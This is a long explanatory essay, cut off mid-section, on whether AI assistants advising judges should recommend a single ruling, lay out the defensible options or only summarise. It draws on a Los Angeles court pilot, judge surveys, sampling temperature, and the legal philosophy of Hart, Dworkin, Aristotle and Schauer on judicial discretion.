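# When an AI assistant should preserve human discretion rather than resolve it consistently

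## The question and where it arises

AI assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help judges, examiners, doctors and public officials with decisions they have the authority to make. Many of these decisions have one right answer that any competent person can check. In others, the rules permit several answers, and careful people who read the same file under the same standards choose differently. Discretion is the authority to make that choice. An assistant asked such a question can recommend one answer, the same one to everybody who asks. It can set out the permitted answers, with the best argument against the one it leans towards. Or it can summarise the material without recommending anything. People who work on courts and on AI disagree about which of these it should do, and when. Some courts are already testing tools that must take one of these approaches.

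### The Learned Hand pilot

In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County began testing a tool from Learned Hand, a startup that sells AI to courts. The court is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year, according to Learned Hand's 18 March release announcing the partnership.

The tool does much of what a law clerk does. Legaltech Hub's directory entry *Learned Hand AI* describes the steps. A judge or staff attorney uploads the case papers, or the software pulls them from the court's own system. It extracts the facts, identifies the disputed issues and sorts each side's arguments. It then analyses the motion (a party's request for a ruling) under the jurisdiction's procedural standard for that type of motion, and checks whether each case a party cites exists and supports the party's point. Finally, it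 drafts a research memo, an analysis of the issues or a proposed order, with links to the sources. The software can also use samples from the individual judge, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

A research memo can leave the result open, but a proposed order normally has to grant or deny the motion, in whole or in part.

The pilot is small, with six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys using the tool under a contract worth roughly $314,000, according to CalMatters' May 2026 news investigation, *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. In neighbouring Riverside County, seven civil and probate attorneys have access under a $10,000 agreement. They mainly use it to draft research memos, and the court says they do not use it for tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before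 a hearing. The software runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Los Angeles has so far used it only in civil cases, though the contract includes a plan for testing it in criminal, family and probate divisions. The court planned to review the tool every quarter, so the number of users and the range of motions may have changed since the spring.

Litigants learn little about this. Both courts require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a draft that a judge edits seems to fall outside the rule. Both refused to tell CalMatters whether the parties know that a court is testing the tool on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said that the court is testing the tool on motions that judges have already decided, away from live cases, and is months if not years from adopting such a tool. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and it's unclear whether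 the spokesperson's account is consistent with that of the court's executive officer, David Slayton, who described judges using the software to help draft tentative rulings.

Learned Hand reports wider use outside California. The company announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court in August 2025 (Learned Hand, 2025) and now says that trial courts in ten states use its technology. Those courts serve over 20 million people, according to *Shlomo Klapper*, Stanford Law School's conference biography of the company's founder. Scottish Legal News reported in *England: Judges to test AI assistants* that the UK's Ministry of Justice also plans to test AI that analyses case material and does legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales.

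Klapper's main argument for the tool is workload. He told CalMatters that courts can't hire fast enough to keep up with filings, so every judge and staff attorney should have an AI clerk. He also argued that people can test software for bias in a way that they can't test a human judge, a point that critics of AI in courts tend to pass over. He does not claim that his software is free of bias, and the company had not yet published the results of its own tests.

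The company goes further in its marketing. Its profile, the National Law Review's *Learned Hand* page, promises "consistent, impartial legal analysis, all without compromising judicial discretion". Slayton, for the court, said that generative AI will not "replace judicial discretion". Consistency and discretion are probably compatible on most motions, because the law supports only one result and a good clerk would find it. They conflict in contested cases, which competent judges with the same facts and standards would decide differently and defensibly. If the tool's analysis reaches the same result for every judge in such a case, it has picked one of the permitted answers, and if it leaves the result open, rulings will vary from judge to judge as before.

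A Los Angeles judge who spoke to CalMatters anonymously had heard colleagues suggest at a luncheon that the tool might one day draft tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. (Slayton and Klapper deny any such plan, though the contract would permit it.) The judge feared that courts would take the draft as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis", and that the result would be "a one-size-fits-all style of justice". The first fear is about a draft's influence on one judge in one case. The second is about the effect of every judge using the same drafter, and it would remain even if no judge deferred too much.

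Both fears apply even if the software is good at law. The court told CalMatters that it evaluates the tool by the standards it applies to human clerks: accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing and reliable work. A draft could meet all of these standards without showing the judge that the law allowed a different ruling. It is also unsafe to assume that AI models reason poorly about law. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky. In 2025, he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. The model sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky still concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate there. Stronger models have come out since. Ho and Martin want the judiciary to run its own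 secure sandbox, where judges could try the leading models.

### How many judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in their study population, drawn in proportion to the numbers in each type of court. Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

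Judges mostly used AI for work only indirectly related to their decisions. Legal research was the most common use (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Only five judges (4.5%) said they used AI to inform decisions, and two (1.8%) said they used it to make them.

With 112 replies, sampling error alone is around nine percentage points either way on a figure near one half. Judges with strong feelings about AI may also have been more likely to answer, or less willing to admit to using it. Only six appeals judges replied. Fifteen respondents said in one place that they used a listed AI tool and in another that they did not use AI in their work. The survey is also a year old and the field changes quickly, so current use is probably higher.

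Research and decision-making also overlap more than the questionnaire's categories suggest. A judge who asks an AI tool what courts treat as an adequate excuse for lateness is doing legal research. But if the tool answers with a memo that weighs the factors and reaches a conclusion, it has informed the decision, whether or not the judge would report it that way. Judges may also be unaware of some AI use in their chambers. They reported more research use by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, some said they didn't know what their staff did, and about a quarter had no official policy on AI use.

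### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text, until the reply is complete.

The numbers inside the function, its weights, come from training. Developers first adjust them so that the model predicts existing text well, and then so that it produces replies that human raters or automated graders score highly. The weights then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

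Engineers call the picking of each token sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the likeliest token. Suppose that a model has written "The request is" and gives "granted" a probability of 70% and "denied" 30%, with nothing else in the running. At temperature 1 the software draws at exactly those odds. At any other temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

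*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At a temperature of 0.5, "granted" comes up 84% of the time. At 0.2 it comes up almost 99% of the time, and at zero the software takes the top token, so "granted" appears on every run, barring small numerical differences between machines. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers its share to 60%.

A model can give different answers to the same question, but this is a poor substitute for disagreement among judges. Judges who differ over a request usually have reasons, whereas two runs of a model may differ only because of random sampling. Since each later word depends on the words before it, the justification that follows will tend to fit whichever result came up. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, but their runs can still diverge at random during that reasoning.

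The arithmetic also shows how a model's slight lean toward one answer can become nearly a rule. The model in the example favoured "granted" by 70 to 30, which is roughly how a divided bench might split. At a low temperature, nearly every judge who asked would get "granted". They are all querying the same weights, usually under the same hidden instructions from the vendor, and in similar cases they supply similar papers. A hundred human clerks would differ in education and temperament. The model's answers do vary with how a judge words the request, which documents go in, and any samples of that judge's own work. Combining models from three companies, as Learned Hand does, makes the tool less dependent on the quirks of any one model, but if every judge on the platform gets the same combination, they are all still relying on the same tool.

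### A late filing and three replies

In a hypothetical case, a supplier sues a small building firm over an unpaid invoice and asks the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. The firm files its opposing brief nine days late. Under the court's rule, a judge may excuse a late filing for "good cause", a phrase the rule does not define. If the judge refuses, the firm will probably lose without a hearing on whether it owed the money.

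Nobody disputes the facts. In the firm's favour, its lawyer was in hospital for emergency surgery in the week of the deadline, and the delay hasn't harmed the supplier, since no evidence has been lost and the court's schedule hasn't changed. Against the firm, the same lawyer had already missed one deadline in the case and been warned, and a colleague in the same office could have asked for more time before the deadline but didn't. The judge asks an assistant for help.

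The assistant could recommend a ruling:

> The court should excuse the late filing. Counsel's emergency surgery explains the delay, which was short and did not harm the supplier. The earlier missed deadline and the failure to request an extension weigh against the firm, but not enough to deny it a hearing on the merits. A proposed order follows.

It could set out the defensible rulings, with the strongest dissent from the one it leans towards:

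The rule permits at least three rulings: excuse the delay unconditionally, excuse it on condition that the firm pays any costs it caused, or refuse to excuse it. The surgery and the lack of harm give some support to excusing it unconditionally. The best argument against doing so is that the firm had already been warned and a colleague could have asked for more time in a few lines. If a second lapse has no consequences, deadlines constrain only the parties who choose to meet them. The choice depends on how the court weighs diligence against deciding cases on their merits.

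Or it could summarise and stop there:

> The brief was due on 3 March and arrived on 12 March. The rule requires good cause. Counsel had emergency surgery that week, and the supplier reports no harm from the delay. Counsel had missed an earlier deadline and received a warning, and a colleague was available but did not request an extension. The court decides whether this amounts to good cause.

The facts and citations in all three replies are accurate. In this one case, the replies differ in what the judge reads before forming a view. The first gives a result and reasons that the judge could sign as written. The second takes longer to read and makes it obvious that refusing is an option. The third leaves the weighing to the judge, who may have forty other motions that day and may have wanted help with it.

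If one in a hundred of the Los Angeles court's new cases raised a question like this, its judges would make about 12,000 such rulings a year. Without an assistant, firms with the same excuse would win before some judges and lose before others, and a firm that lost could fairly complain that the outcome had depended on which judge it was assigned. If an assistant always recommended excusing the delay and judges mostly agreed, that complaint would largely disappear. The county would also have a settled answer to a question that the rule had left to each judge, without any legislature or appeals court having chosen that answer.

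## What discretion is, and what only looks like it

An assistant that always excused the builder's late filing would take a choice away from judges only if the law had given them one. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether it ever does, and the two main positions lead to different advice for an assistant. In practice, judges also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with discretion, such as a missing document or a bad night's sleep.

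### Why rules run out

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of discretion in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Its seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, uses the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car or a bus, but it is much less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's toy car with an electric motor. General rules have plain cases, where everyone agrees, and unclear ones, where there are reasons on both sides and no agreed usage to settle the matter. Hart calls this open texture. An official facing an unclear case has to decide whether it is enough like the plain ones in the respects that matter. Hart calls that a choice, even when the official has good reasons for it.

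Better drafting would change which cases are unclear, but some would remain. Because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, they haven't finished deciding what they want. The people who banned cars had decided that a quiet park was worth the loss of the cars, but not whether it was worth disappointing a child with a toy, because that question had never come up. They could have defined "vehicle" so tightly that no official would face the question, but then they would have settled it "in advance, but also in the dark".

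Brian Bix argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) that Hart's main point was about policy rather than vague words. On Bix's reading, Hart wanted officials to apply rules in a way that leaves them some discretion. A model that knew exactly how people use the word "vehicle" could resolve the word's vagueness, but on this reading it could still have no answer about the toy car, because nobody has yet decided how to weigh quiet against children's fun.

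Hart also thought that legal rules were unclear only at their edges. People usually apply them to themselves without asking an official. An assistant that answered a question about a delivery van in the park with a range of defensible views would be wrong about the law.

### Rules and standards

Some laws deliberately leave much to be decided case by case, and a "good cause" rule is one of them. Hart's main example was the duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people. Lawmakers can write a fairly simple rule against killing, because few circumstances change anyone's view of it, and a simple rule about which side of the road to drive on, because having a fixed answer matters more than which answer it is. A rule about care is harder to write because the right precautions depend on the circumstances. "Stop, look and listen" is good advice for most drivers but bad advice for one rushing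 a man to hospital before he bleeds to death. So the law requires reasonable care, and courts decide afterwards what that meant in each case.

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow turned this into an economic argument in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, lawmakers work out the content before people act, and with a standard, a court works it out afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to follow or apply them. Rules therefore tend to be worthwhile where similar situations recur often, and standards where situations are rare or varied. So a question that came up 12,000 times a year in one county would be a strong candidate for a rule, unless the excuses varied so much that no rule could sort them sensibly. A good AI assistant makes a standard easy to apply, which weakens one of the usual reasons for a legislature to write a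 rule.

### Free choice and the last word

Lawyers use "discretion" in several senses, and Ronald Dworkin's *The Model of Rules* (1967) distinguishes three. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the order sets a standard, but the sergeant needs judgment to apply it. Dworkin calls this discretion in a weak sense. If nobody can overrule the sergeant's selection, he also has discretion in a second weak sense. But if the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men he likes, he has discretion in the strong sense, because the lieutenant has set no standard for choosing them. Others could still criticise the sergeant for choosing stupidly or spitefully, but they couldn't accuse him of disobeying the order.

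Having the last word is easy to confuse with having a free choice. In a talk to federal appeals judges, *Appellate Review of Trial Court Discretion* (1975), the Columbia law professor Maurice Rosenberg tried to distinguish them. He called freedom from rules "decision-liberating" discretion and freedom from correction on appeal "review-limiting" discretion, which he described as "a limited right to be wrong". Review-limiting discretion varies in strength. In a 1948 injury case, three appeals judges thought the trial judge should have asked the jury for specific written findings, but they upheld his refusal. At the other extreme, New York's highest court acknowledged a lower court's discretion in a dispute over watered-down Scotch whisky, but reversed the decision because it disagreed with the reasoning.

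Rosenberg's best example is a railway worker called Barrett, who won $12,500 for an accident that he said had left him with an uncontrollable head twitch. After the trial, the railway's investigators filmed him going at least two hours without twitching. When Barrett learned they were following him, the twitch came back, and it lasted until the railway's deadline for requesting a new trial had passed. The trial judge saw "some strange things" in the case but refused to set the award aside for fraud. The appeals court upheld the refusal and said it would also have upheld the opposite ruling.

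Whether Barrett was faking is a question of fact with one right answer. Either ruling would have survived an appeal, but that doesn't make both correct. An assistant that finds appeals courts upholding opposite rulings on similar facts could easily conclude, wrongly, that either answer is permitted.

The appeals court deferred because the trial judge had watched Barrett in the courtroom. Rosenberg called this the "you are there" reason and thought it the most useful one for deciding when to defer. It also gives a judge a reason not to defer to an assistant that has read only the papers. But the reason is weak in the late-filing case, where almost everything that matters is on paper.

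Charles Yablon argued in *Justifying the Judge's Hunch* (1990) that the philosophers' account of discretion and the procedural account are both incomplete, because each raises questions that only the other can answer. The Barrett case supports him, because nobody could tell from the outcome of the appeal alone which kind of discretion the trial judge had.

### Dworkin's argument that the law has an answer

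Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in both weak senses. He denied that they have it in the strong sense whenever the rules run out. With a final step that he developed in later work, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. According to Hart, people can identify the law by its source, such as a statute or an earlier judgment. When the rules from those sources don't settle a case, the judge has strong discretion.
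2. But judges in hard cases use principles as well as rules. In 1889, New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, so the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.
3. Principles have weight. A rule either applies or doesn't, whereas a principle counts in favour of one side and can lose to a weightier one.
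4. Judges are not free to ignore these principles. A judge who did so would be making a legal mistake, so the principles are part of the law.
5. The law therefore continues after the rules stop. A judge who weighs principles is using judgment to apply a standard, as the sergeant did when he looked for his most experienced men.
6. In a developed legal system, the principles nearly always favour one side on balance. That side has a right to win, even if competent lawyers can't agree on which side it is.

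Dworkin also noted that judges write as though they are looking for the law, even in the hardest cases, and that lawyers address them the same way. If judges were making new law, he argued, unelected officials would be legislating, and the losing party would be held to a law that didn't exist when they acted.

In a reply published after his death, Hart agreed that judges reason from principles and from analogies with existing law, even when the text doesn't settle a case. But in a hard case, different principles support different analogies, and the law contains no agreed ranking of them, so reasoning from principle only delays the judge's choice. Removing that choice would take further principles that fixed the weights for every such conflict. On the other points, Hart noted that distinguished judges had openly admitted to making law in small gaps, and that legislatures routinely delegate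 limited law-making to officials and can usually reverse the results. He added that where the law was unsettled, the loser had no settled law to rely on.

The dispute depends on step 6. Dworkin can't prove that step by pointing to cases, since he accepts that a right answer may be impossible to demonstrate. Hart can't use cases to disprove it either, because failing to find the weights doesn't show that there aren't any.

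Both accounts fit a line of cases from Rosenberg's talk. A federal rule let a trial court accept a late request for a jury "in its discretion," with no further guidance. Appeals courts at first upheld almost any ruling, but over the years their opinions converged on two conditions: the delay must not harm the opponent, and the party must have a decent excuse. A follower of Dworkin would say that the courts had found what the law required all along, while a follower of Hart would say that they had made a choice many times and gradually turned it into law. Hart's account seems more natural because the rule mentioned neither condition, but nothing in the record rules out Dworkin's.

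Hart wrote up a 1956 talk to a Harvard faculty group as the essay *Discretion* (2013), which most scholars believed lost until Geoffrey Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013), described finding copies in the law school's library. Hart begins by asking what discretion is, why legal systems tolerate it and whether they must. As Shaw summarises the answer, discretion lies between arbitrary choice and the application of a fixed rule, so a person who decides on a whim is not exercising it. Goran Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, adds that Hart recognised both express and tacit discretion. The good-cause rule gives express discretion because it openly leaves a decision to the judge. An official who rules on the toy car exercises tacit discretion, while appearing only to interpret a word.

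### What an assistant should do under each view

On Hart's view, if the law permits three rulings on the late filing, a memo that presents only one is incomplete. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, the California judge Karin Schwartz (2026) uses the term "discretion flattening" for the danger that AI analysis, even when it is correct, can hide or narrow the choices the law leaves open. When a rule lists several factors without weights, she writes, "The weighing was the judging." This is close to Hart's point about the missing ranking, applied to a tool that supplies an unstated ranking.

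On Dworkin's view, at most one of the same three rulings is right. An assistant could still reasonably list all three to show its uncertainty, just as a doctor lists three possible diagnoses without thinking that the patient has all of them. But it would be wrong to tell the judge that any of the three will do. A judge who follows Dworkin has a duty to look for the best answer, and would want to know which ruling the assistant favours, how confident it is and what the best objection is.

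If an assistant reports 70% for excusing the delay, the meaning of that number also depends on which view we take. For Dworkin, it could be an estimate of the chance that excusing the delay is legally correct. For Hart, if the case really is at the edge, there is no such chance to estimate, and the number could at most be a prediction of the share of judges who would excuse it.

The disagreement between Hart and Dworkin matters most if models become better lawyers than judges. If Dworkin is right, a model could find the correct answer to hard cases more often than the judges it advises, and uniform rulings would then mostly be an improvement. If Hart is right, legal skill alone can't decide these cases, because the law leaves a choice that someone has to make. Dworkin's supporters would have trouble showing that a model was more accurate than judges, because there is no agreed set of correct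 answers to hard cases to test it against.

An assistant doesn't have to settle any of this before it writes a memo. It can say that reasonable judges could rule either way, which is true on both views, whereas the claim that the law permits either ruling is true only on Hart's.

The wording of the legal rule matters too. *Issues of judgment*, a text on tribunal practice, separates applying a standard, such as reasonableness, from exercising a power, such as the power to manage a case. Under the late-filing rule, the judge does both, first deciding whether emergency surgery amounts to good cause, given the earlier warning, and then whether to use a power that the rule says the judge "may" use. Dworkin's argument applies most directly to the first decision. The word "may" looks more like the lieutenant's permission to pick any five men, so even Dworkin's followers might accept that the judge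 has a real choice over, for instance, whether to make the firm pay the costs of the delay.

### Four other reasons why judges disagree

Suppose Judge Alvarez would excuse a late filing and Judge Brandt would not. Before an assistant treats this as a contested case, it should check for more ordinary explanations.

Alvarez and Brandt may be working from different facts. The file shows that a colleague could have asked for more time, but perhaps not whether the colleague knew about the deadline. Alvarez assumes the colleague didn't know, and Brandt assumes the colleague did. The test is whether more information would end the disagreement. If a short statement from the colleague would do so, the assistant should point out the gap instead of drafting two defensible rulings. A fact missing from one file doesn't give the judge any extra choice, whereas Hart's legislators left judges a choice because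 they couldn't foresee future cases.

They may be making different predictions. Brandt thinks this lawyer will probably miss another deadline and delay the trial, while Alvarez thinks it unlikely. No document can settle that today, but an assistant can ask both judges to assume the same forecast, say a one-in-five chance of another lapse, and see whether they still disagree. If they agree, they were arguing about the forecast, and data on how often lawyers miss a third deadline might help. If they still disagree, at least part of the dispute is about how much a further delay would matter.

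One of them may have made a plain error. Perhaps Brandt misread 12 March as 21 March, or wrongly believes that the rule bars relief for any party with a previous warning. The test is whether the judge would withdraw the reason on seeing the mistake. Hart's example was the official scorer of a game, whose ruling is final even if he was drunk and recorded a run that never happened. The scoring rule hasn't changed, so his ruling is still wrong. If the score really were whatever the scorer chose, it would be a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Rosenberg's right to be wrong protects many errors from reversal, but an assistant that treated a protected error as a permitted option would be helping to repeat it.

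The test detects only "plain" mistakes, meaning slips that Alvarez and Brandt would both recognise once shown. On Dworkin's view, one of them is probably still mistaken after both have checked everything, but neither can show the other such a slip, so the test can't detect the mistake.

Finally, the difference may come from the judge's mood. Brandt might have refused after a long afternoon of bad excuses and granted the same request the next morning. The test is whether the judge would decide the same file the same way tomorrow, without remembering today's answer. A decision that changes with the judge's mood fails Hart's definition, because the judge's reasons haven't changed. Psychologists call this noise, which is unwanted variation among judgments that should match. A changed answer isn't noise if the judge thought about the problem overnight and found a better argument. A stable answer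 proves little by itself, since a judge can repeat the same error every day, and a model at a temperature of zero will normally repeat its answer whether or not it is good.

Hart may have underrated this last problem. Paul Freund, one of the Harvard professors, had asked what psychological conditions a person needs to use discretion soundly. Hart left the question out of *Discretion* because he thought it would probably disappear once everyone was clear about what discretion is, though he admitted that he might be wrong. He probably was, since Brandt could understand the concept perfectly and still be harsher at five o'clock.

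Now suppose that both judges have the colleague's statement, accept the same forecast, have made no mistakes and give the same answers a week later. Alvarez still thinks that losing a case without a hearing is far too harsh a penalty for a harmless nine-day delay. Brandt still thinks that a lawyer who has had one warning shouldn't need a second, and that acting as if he did is unfair to punctual lawyers. This is a contested case. Hart would say that the law permits both rulings, Dworkin would say that one of the judges is wrong, and we can't use the four tests to decide which philosopher to believe.

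### Bail

The explanations are harder to separate when more than one applies to the same decision. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to forecast what the defendant will do and weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk to others.

A simple model separates these parts. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant, if released, will flee or commit a serious offence, let *H* be the harm if that happens, and let *L* be the harm of locking up someone who hasn't been convicted. If the judge just compares expected harms, detention is the better option when

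*p* × *H* > *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/*H*.

Suppose Alvarez thinks the harm from a bad release is twice as serious as the harm of detention, so her threshold is 50%. Brandt thinks it is five times as serious, which gives a threshold of 20%. They agree on the facts and that this defendant's risk is 30%, but Alvarez releases him and Brandt detains him.

The test for missing facts now gives a misleading result. If both judges knew for certain what the defendant would do, *p* would be 0 or 1 and they would always agree, so more information would end a disagreement that is about the value of liberty. To be useful, the test has to count only information that somebody could get before the ruling. If such information moved the risk to 10% or 60%, the two judges would agree. If it put the risk anywhere between 20% and 50%, they would still disagree, however reliable the figure. More accurate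 prediction could therefore greatly reduce the number of contested bail cases without resolving the rest.

Real cases are messier. The forecast depends on choices, such as whether missing a hearing because the bus didn't come counts as fleeing, or whether an arrest without a conviction counts as an offence. A missed court date on the record may belong to someone else with the same name. The judge may be tired. The law often limits the weighing, for example through a presumption in favour of release, but it rarely sets a number for *L*/*H*. Some people reject the whole calculation because they think a court shouldn't take away a person's liberty for something that person hasn't done.

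An assistant could report the 30%, with its margin of error and a definition of what it predicts, and leave the threshold to the judge. If it recommends detention instead, it has also chosen a threshold. On this model, detaining someone at a risk of 30% makes sense only if a bad release is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as the detention. A judge who reads only the recommendation can't tell that the assistant assumed this.

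## Why law leaves some decisions to judgment, and how it protects them

A legislature could set the bail threshold itself, for instance by ordering detention whenever the risk is above 30%. Legislatures rarely do this, and defenders of discretion give three main reasons why they shouldn't. First, general rules go wrong in particular cases. Second, people have a right to a decision by somebody who has heard them and can answer for the result. Third, the choice belongs to the office the legislature gave it to. A good enough model might solve the first problem without a judge, but its accuracy would not make it answerable for the result or give it the authority to decide.

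### Fit

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10) for correcting the law case by case, a practice he called equity:

1. Laws are general, because lawmakers can't list every case in advance.
2. On some subjects, no general statement is right every time. Lawmakers choose one that is right for the usual case, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.
3. When an unusual case arises and the law gives a bad result, this need not mean that anyone drafted it badly. Human affairs vary too much for a general law to fit them all.
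4. The right decision in such a case is the one the lawmakers would have made if they had known about it.
5. Somebody therefore needs the power to correct the law in particular cases.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law that punishes anyone who wounds another person with iron. A man who happens to be wearing a ring hits someone, and he is guilty under the written law, though the lawmakers were presumably thinking of weapons. Aristotle also compares equity to the lead ruler that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

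The law about iron does cover the ring but gives a bad result there, whereas it was unclear whether the park rule covered Hart's toy car at all. Modern legislatures often write the correction into the rule. For example, a filing deadline is a general law in Aristotle's sense, but a "good cause" exception lets a judge extend it for a lawyer who was in surgery. Appeals courts can also learn from judges who rule differently from one another, as they did with late requests for a jury.

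The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made the best case against step 5 in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy diners. The ban keeps out a well-behaved dog and does nothing about a screaming child. Schauer accepted that rules fail in this way. But a waiter who may admit any dog that won't annoy people is judging annoyance for himself rather than following a rule about dogs, and he may judge badly or favour his friends. People adopt rules partly because they don't trust whoever would make the exceptions.

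A little arithmetic shows how demanding this objection is. Suppose that a rule gives the wrong result in 5% of cases. An official with the power to depart from it catches 80% of those, but also makes a wrong exception in a share *w* of the other 95%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the power does more good than harm only when

0.05 × 0.80 > 0.95 × *w*, or *w* < 4.2%.

An official who wrongly makes an exception in one of every twenty ordinary cases therefore does more harm than good, even if the official correctly makes one in four out of five cases where the rule fails.

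Aristotle shared some of this worry. Early in the *Rhetoric* he recommends that laws settle as much as possible and leave little to judges, who have to decide quickly and can be swayed by their friendships, hatreds and interests.

The usual reply is that officials can have a limited power to correct a rule. Schauer himself was sympathetic to officials following the rule unless the reasons against it are especially strong. Such an official might correct only 40% of the rule's failures but make a wrong exception in only 0.5% of ordinary cases. That would fix 2% of all cases and spoil about 0.5%. Appeals and written reasons should reduce the mistakes further. So the dispute between Aristotle and Schauer is largely about how reliable particular officials are, and the answer could easily differ between a trial judge and a parking inspector. A legislature that writes "good cause" into a law trusts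 judges with the exceptions, whereas the US Congress trusted them less when it ordered guidelines for federal sentencing.

Aristotle's argument does not require whoever corrects the law to be human. If a model catches more of a rule's failures than a judge does and makes fewer wrong exceptions, then fitting the law to the case is a reason to prefer the model.

### Answerability

Lawyers sum up the right to a hearing in the Latin maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, explain what it demands of a decision-maker. Listening politely isn't enough, because somebody who has already made up their mind can't give a fair hearing. But a judge who always agrees with the better advocate isn't deciding either. The decision has to respond to the arguments and still be the judge's own. An argument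 for human judgment follows from this:

1. When officials take away someone's liberty or property, that person is entitled to argue against it beforehand and to hear the reasons afterwards.
2. Arguing is pointless unless whoever decides has taken in the argument and could be persuaded by it.
3. The reasons satisfy the person's complaint only if they are the ones that led to the decision, and only if somebody will defend them and bear the consequences if they are bad.
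4. Nobody can remove a model from office, discipline it or hold it in contempt. A judge who merely signs a model's answer can face consequences for it, but had no reasons of their own for choosing it.
5. So the person with authority should consider the case and reach the decision personally.

Tamez and Symons argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that people respect judges largely because judges give reasons. They conclude that opaque tools that reduce the need for reasons would weaken the courts' legitimacy, even if the tools also made rulings faster and less biased.

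A sceptic can reply that human judges don't meet this standard. Law clerks draft many opinions, and judges may write their reasons to justify a hunch. A model can read every page and respond to every argument, and some litigants might prefer it. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites a survey by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which Black participants rated courts that used AI as more legitimate and procedurally fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. Suttle and Lillis note that in classical times people valued the hearing partly because it made the right answer more likely. If accuracy is the only reason to value a hearing, a more accurate model would provide a better one.

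A judge who sentences a man without letting him speak has wronged him even if the sentence is correct, so accuracy probably isn't the whole point. The comparison with clerks is harder to answer, because a judge can question either a clerk or a model about a draft, and neither explanation is guaranteed to describe how the draft came about. The best answer is that judges can answer for a ruling, whoever wrote the words, if they have examined the draft, considered the alternatives and are ready to defend the ruling, but not if they have only checked that it reads well. On this argument, judges may use AI drafts but must work through the choice before signing.

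American law imposes this requirement in principle but makes compliance nearly impossible to check. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed maximum charges for livestock traders at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect and sift the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself. By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the traders' lawyers had questioned the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied. The Court said they should never have been allowed to, because nobody may question a judge that way.

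### Authority

Even a perfectly accurate and courteous adviser might have no right to make the choice:

1. When the law permits several answers, picking one of them is an exercise of public power.
2. The legislature gave that power to a particular office, with its own rules about appointment, independence, removal and appeal.
3. An adviser does not hold the office. Its job is to inform the person who does.
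4. If the officeholder routinely adopts the adviser's choice, the adviser is exercising the power in practice.
5. Nobody granted the adviser that power, so the adviser should leave the choice to the officeholder.

Step 1 relies on Hart's view. If Dworkin is right instead, an adviser who finds the correct answer hasn't made a choice on anyone's behalf, but the legislature still assigned the judge to find it.

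The English High Court applied similar reasoning to a human adviser in *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). A company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister, who had the power to decide, refused under a policy of releasing such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide.

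One objection is that officeholders rely on other people all the time, and choosing whom to trust is part of their job. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), English law has let civil servants take decisions in a minister's name. Similarly, a judge who concludes from experience that a tool is nearly always right, and relies on it, is arguably using the authority of the office rather than giving it up.

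The justification for *Carltona* doesn't carry over well, though. A minister answers to Parliament for officials who work in the minister's own department and under the minister's direction, and a judge has no such relation to a software company. Finding a tool's advice good in one case is also different from adopting a standing practice of following it. Still, the objection shows that the argument from authority is limited to who may hand over the choice, and gives no reason why a human must always make it. A legislature could openly give the choice to a machine, and step 5 would then no longer hold.

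### The rule against fettering

English law protects official discretion by forbidding officials to "fetter" it, that is, to adopt a policy so rigid that no applicant could change the outcome. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). A statute provided that the government "may" give grants to firms buying new equipment, and officials decided not to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grant for them.

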